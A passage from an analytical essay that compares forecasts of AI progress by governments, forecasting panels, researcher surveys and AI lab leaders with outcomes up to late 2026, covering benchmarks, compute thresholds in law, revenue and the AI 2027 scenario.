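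The IEA similarly calculates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. This increase is also relative to a scenario that nobody will be able to observe, in which AI does not cause that growth.

### Scenarios in place of forecasts

Governments have mostly used scenarios to describe what AI systems may be able to do in the future. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science described five possible versions of 2030, ranging from one with highly capable and unpredictable systems to one in which AI disappoints. In early 2026 the OECD published four paths to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

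None of the nine scenarios is assigned a probability, so their accuracy cannot be scored. Because they range from stagnation to acceleration, at least one will resemble the outcome whatever happens. Such exercises are meant to help a ministry check whether its plans would still work if something unexpected happened. They can do that, but they provide no evidence about whether governments expect too much or too little of AI.

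The International AI Safety Report comes closer to forecasting. A panel of independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes it with the backing of about 30 governments. Most of its discussion of future abilities describes how uncertain experts are or how far they disagree, so readers could not judge those passages right or wrong. Its most specific projections concern training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the interim edition of May 2024, the panel projected that if trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023. In January 2025, it changed that projection to about 100 times and projected 10,000 times by 2030.

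Outside estimates put the training compute of the largest models of 2023 at a few times 10^25 operations, so the projection for 2026 implies training runs of roughly 10^27 or more. The deadline is less than a month away. But compute is only an input, so meeting the projection would not show that anyone had correctly forecast what the models can do.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have nevertheless used compute as a stand-in for a model's ability. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and so needs extra safeguards.

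A threshold is a rule rather than a forecast, and whoever set it may have chosen a round number knowing it was crude. But it only works if two predictions hold. Models trained with more compute must generally be more capable, and the compute needed to reach a worrying level of ability must stay roughly the same as when the law was written. The second prediction can fail even if the first holds. Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need only 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below both thresholds.

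In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gave evidence against the American threshold. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in ability, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high. President Trump had revoked the executive order in January 2025, but if it had still been in force with the same threshold, it would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

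This is one company's account of its own models, though Anthropic is in a better position than anyone else to know the figures. It shows that a model can reach the frontier with far less compute than the safety panel's trend would suggest. It does not show that the European threshold has failed, because a model trained with less than 10^26 operations may still have used more than 10^25. It also does not refute the panel's projection for 2026, which requires only a few very large models from any developer.

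The American threshold was wrong in a similar way to the solar cost projections, since in both cases officials expected a given result to need more resources than it did. But this is only one case, and extending a simple trend would not have been more accurate. In 2023 the compute used for the largest models was growing several-fold each year, and extending that growth would have put the leading models of 2026 far above 10^26.

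The European law is easier to correct. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. It can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence, such as test results or the number of users, suggests the model is just as capable.

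## Forecasts of AI by labs, experts and forecasting panels

Forecasting panels, researchers and AI companies have published many more testable predictions about AI's abilities than governments have. The panels have mostly underestimated progress, at least on tests of ability and in revenue. Company leaders have more often expected change to come sooner than it did, especially in ordinary workplaces.

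### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or who later did very well on a public forecasting site. Both the tournament and the site dealt largely with world politics, so the label is evidence of general forecasting skill rather than knowledge of AI.

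| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | Todd | 6 hours (range about 5–9) | On track in October |
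| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Leading AI companies' yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | Not yet known, possibly too high |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they scale up a company's recent sales to a full year.

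Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 as a member of an expert panel, and did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. Most other panellists expected lower scores. The target date is a few weeks away, but a record score cannot fall, so the forecast is already certain to be too low. The superforecasters' log error on revenue is small so far, at −0.11, but it will grow if sales keep rising.

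Todd gives two reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also hadn't appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd scored the forecasts informally, comparing each with the latest figure rather than using a rule that rewards well-judged probabilities. The verdict on company leaders is a rule of thumb that whatever they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Calling this "slightly too optimistic" is generous, since some events took three times as long as expected.

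### The MATH benchmark and the 2022 tournament

Forecasters had made a larger mistake about mathematics four years earlier. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of four benchmark scores. One was for MATH, a new set of school competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%, a log error of −1.4. The forecasters had expected about 52% in 2025, so models almost reached that level three years early.

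The forecasts for Steinhardt's other three questions had smaller errors. They were too low for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (57.1% forecast against 67.5% actual), and for recognising actions in videos (73.0% against 75.3%). They were too high for recognising images altered to fool the model (70.4% against 66.6%). Two of the four outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. MATH was only a few months old, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend.

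The next large test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in June 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Outcomes are now known for 38 of its 172 questions, including four on AI benchmarks. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

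| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models raised all four scores, so this was closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The jump in MATH scores came just as the tournament was starting, which gave the participants a warning that Steinhardt's forecasters lacked.

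Participants in the same tournament were far too optimistic about some other technologies, so they did not share a general pessimism. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, and the two groups' median forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high.

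The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be due partly to optimism about their own fields rather than greater knowledge. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not outperform the trend rule.

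### A panel that answers repeatedly

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In the panel's fourth round, which ended in December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

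The forecast did miss, but the benchmark's small size makes the miss look larger than it was. A reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved two that none of them had.

The eighth round, in April and May 2026, asked about METR's time horizon, then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

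The experts' forecast implies that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. That matches METR's estimate of the average pace since 2019, but METR had found that the doubling time since 2024 was closer to four months. Doubling every four months would give a time horizon of about 6.4 hours by the end of 2026, close to Todd's forecast. The typical panellist may therefore have correctly extended the older, slower trend instead of the recent one.

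By this round, superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts. They expected models to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Since the previous summer, their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 had also risen about twice as much as the experts' estimate. Todd's ranking of the groups may not hold for their newer forecasts.

Question wording also led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport one of the panel's results. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked people to predict how panellists would later describe events, not how likely those events were. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

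### Enthusiasts did better on benchmarks

Some forecasters were roughly right about the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey in which the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. AI Digest recruited most of them from its own readers and through posts on X. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

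| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
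| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group's median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right. Todd's forecast was lower, even though it was made months later and for a date a year further ahead. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the record from 2% to 24%, so 40% was a less bold forecast than it looks. Members of the group who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so belief in rapid progress does not explain the group's accuracy.

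The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because it started from an outdated figure. The survey supplied a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which included data from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast also underestimated growth, implying a 3.4-fold increase when revenue grew almost 4.8-fold. The outdated figure and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the log error of −0.64. Outdated costs had a similar effect on projections of solar power.

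The group overestimated public concern by a factor of 3.2. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", which the company did. That outcome depended on OpenAI's judgement as well as its models' capabilities.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of researchers cover more distant events, so most of their forecasts cannot be scored yet, but later rounds show how opinions have changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the dates by which researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform people at all tasks or, in another version of the question, in all occupations.

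| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Opinions varied widely. The 2023 respondents together gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2027.

The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Good forecasters should change their minds when they learn something important, so one large revision after a surprising year is not evidence of bias. The date for all occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

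The wording of the question affects forecasts even more than the year of the survey. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance on AI being able to do all tasks within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for a probability by a given year implied 34 years. The shift since 2022 was still real, because even 34 years was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

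Researchers in the newer surveys predicted later dates for 15 of 18 specific tasks from the 2016 survey. This suggests researchers in 2016 were too optimistic, though part of the shift is automatic. If someone in 2016 expected a task to become feasible by 2020 and researchers in 2022 thought it still wasn't, the new date had to be later.

In 2023, Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, in Asterisk, checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones and found that researchers had been "just right" overall, neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Most of the longer forecasts were still unresolved at the time.

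One of the longer-range forecasts has since proved far too late. In December 2024 the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium problem that September. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

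Counting forecasts as hits or misses can hide how far off each one was. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, marks as false a forecast by another optimist, Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. If the September solution holds up, that forecast was only about nine months too early, while the researchers' median was 28 years too late. The same collection credits Marcus with a correct forecast that no system would complete more than four tasks from a list of difficult challenges in 2025.

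### What the labs said would happen

Some statements by AI companies are forecasts, and others are targets, which the company may also judge for itself.

| Date | Statement | Type | Does the lab control it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI: AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Forecast | Partly | Missed, by one outside count |
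| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Forecast | Only for its own code | Missed for the industry as a whole |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Forecast | Partly | Period not over |
| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Forecast | No | Open until 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Target | Yes | OpenAI said it had met it |
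| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Target | Yes | Not due |

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an outside count by AI Forecast Ledger, lists five settled predictions. Only the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. Besides Altman's and Amodei's, the misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate the labs usually are.

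Amodei's forecast about code did not specify whose code. In October 2025 he said it was already true within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. Even if that was so, the forecast was not true of programmers in general, and most people had understood it to be about them. Anthropic can also raise the share of its own code that AI writes by telling its staff to use AI more.

The ledger's fourth miss came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than people within five years. Hinton has admitted that the job forecast was wrong, according to Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall. A forecast like this requires predicting both what the software can do and how hospitals will respond. Radiologists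 also do much more than read scans.

Amodei's forecast about office jobs is also hard to check. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, inexperienced people made up about 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. Some of its panellists blamed AI for the fall and others blamed the wider economy, so a further fall would not show whether Amodei was right about the cause.

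Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. AI has met that standard in mathematics, but there is no agreed test for "most fields", so people may still disagree about whether the forecast was right when the period ends.

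Amodei's 2023 forecast and the one he made about 20 months later described different levels of AI. In 2023 he was talking about a model that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, a much lower standard than the team of Nobel winners in his later forecast. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* accused him of promising human-level AI in two to three years both times, which would be a systematic bias towards optimism if the date always stayed the same distance away.

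OpenAI's research intern was a target, so meeting it is not evidence of forecasting skill. Altman had warned that the company might "totally fail". OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had succeeded, but the company set the goal, did the work and judged the result. Whether it succeeded also depends heavily on what counts as a research intern. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

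### A scenario that ran ahead of events

People outside the companies have also expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. In February 2026, two of the scenario's creators found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At that rate, progress that the scenario expects in 12 months would take about 18. By July, their preliminary estimate was 75%.

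They had presented the scenario as the single most likely course of events rather than the median outcome, so progress was always likely to fall somewhat behind it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had become only slightly earlier. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this estimate that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

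METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of between 1.3-fold and threefold, so the new dates rely heavily on an uncertain estimate. They also show how quickly the verdict on a forecast can change, since an auditor would have judged the scenario too fast in February but could judge part of it too slow in November.

### Scores, sales and profits

The direction of the error depends heavily on what people were forecasting. The panels underestimated benchmark scores, and nearly everyone underestimated revenue. Forecasters expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. The CBO's forecast of a small productivity gain is similarly cautious but covers the next ten years.

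McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This does not show that any of these panels' forecasts failed. The share also doesn't measure how much each company gained, so total profits from AI could have risen while it stayed the same.

An AI company's sales can grow without raising its customers' profits, because its revenue is their expense. A business may buy AI for thousands of employees in a month but need years to reorganise their work, and a lab cannot force that change the way it can raise a model's test scores through training. The delay would explain why Altman's forecast about the workforce failed in a year when AI revenue grew almost fivefold.

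### How far the comparison with energy and telecom holds

The panels' errors about AI look most like the agencies' errors about solar power. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated language models in 2021–22, the tournament's participants did so in 2022–25, and LEAP's panellists have done so since. These periods barely overlap, but three misses are too few to rule out chance. The record also includes the AI Digest group's benchmark forecasts, which were nearly correct.

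There is less evidence that AI forecasters failed to learn from their mistakes. The EIA and IEA repeated errors from one edition to the next, whereas most of the AI exercises involved different people answering different questions. LEAP will allow a better test because 264 experts and superforecasters answered both its first and eighth rounds. They raised their estimates of AI's impact between the two, but it will take years to find out whether they raised them enough. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting the two mistakes in late 2025.

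The tournament rewarded accuracy, and its participants had no official outlook to defend, yet they still underestimated AI. Forecasters can therefore make this kind of error without institutional pressure. The weak intuition for exponential growth seen in laboratory experiments cannot be the whole explanation either, because the same participants overestimated hydrogen and carbon removal.

Labs, by contrast, have an incentive to make bold forecasts, which can attract investors and staff. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* concluded that executives' statements are weak evidence, and the labs' errors do mostly run in the direction that helps them. But by Todd's account, their forecasts were still more accurate than the panels', perhaps because labs see new models months before anyone else. Readers can also adjust for a bias that is fairly steady.

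The comparison is weakest for benchmarks, because a point on FrontierMath has no fixed meaning outside the test, unlike a gigawatt of solar panels. Researchers design benchmarks that current models fail, and labs then work to raise their scores, so a new benchmark is likely to show rapid progress for a while. Once scores approach 100%, researchers replace the benchmark with a harder one, which has no past scores to extrapolate from. Many forecasting questions are also about the best score by any model, which a lucky result can raise but a poor one cannot lower.

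A modeller in 2010 also had 30 years of falling solar prices to extend, while AI forecasters in early 2025 had several years of slower progress and about a year of faster progress. Choosing the slower trend was a much more defensible mistake than ignoring three decades of data. The tournament's comparison with trend extrapolation covers all 38 questions, most of which were not about AI benchmarks, so it does not show that a simple trend would have predicted the AI results.

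Revenue is the better parallel, since it has no fixed ceiling and a dollar is worth nearly the same in 2026 as in 2024. Forecasters repeated both mistakes from the solar projections, starting from an outdated figure and assuming too little growth. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster AI progress than occurred, projected that the largest company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But these forecasts cover only two years of a single boom, and the companies' largest customers could still cut their spending if profits do not follow.
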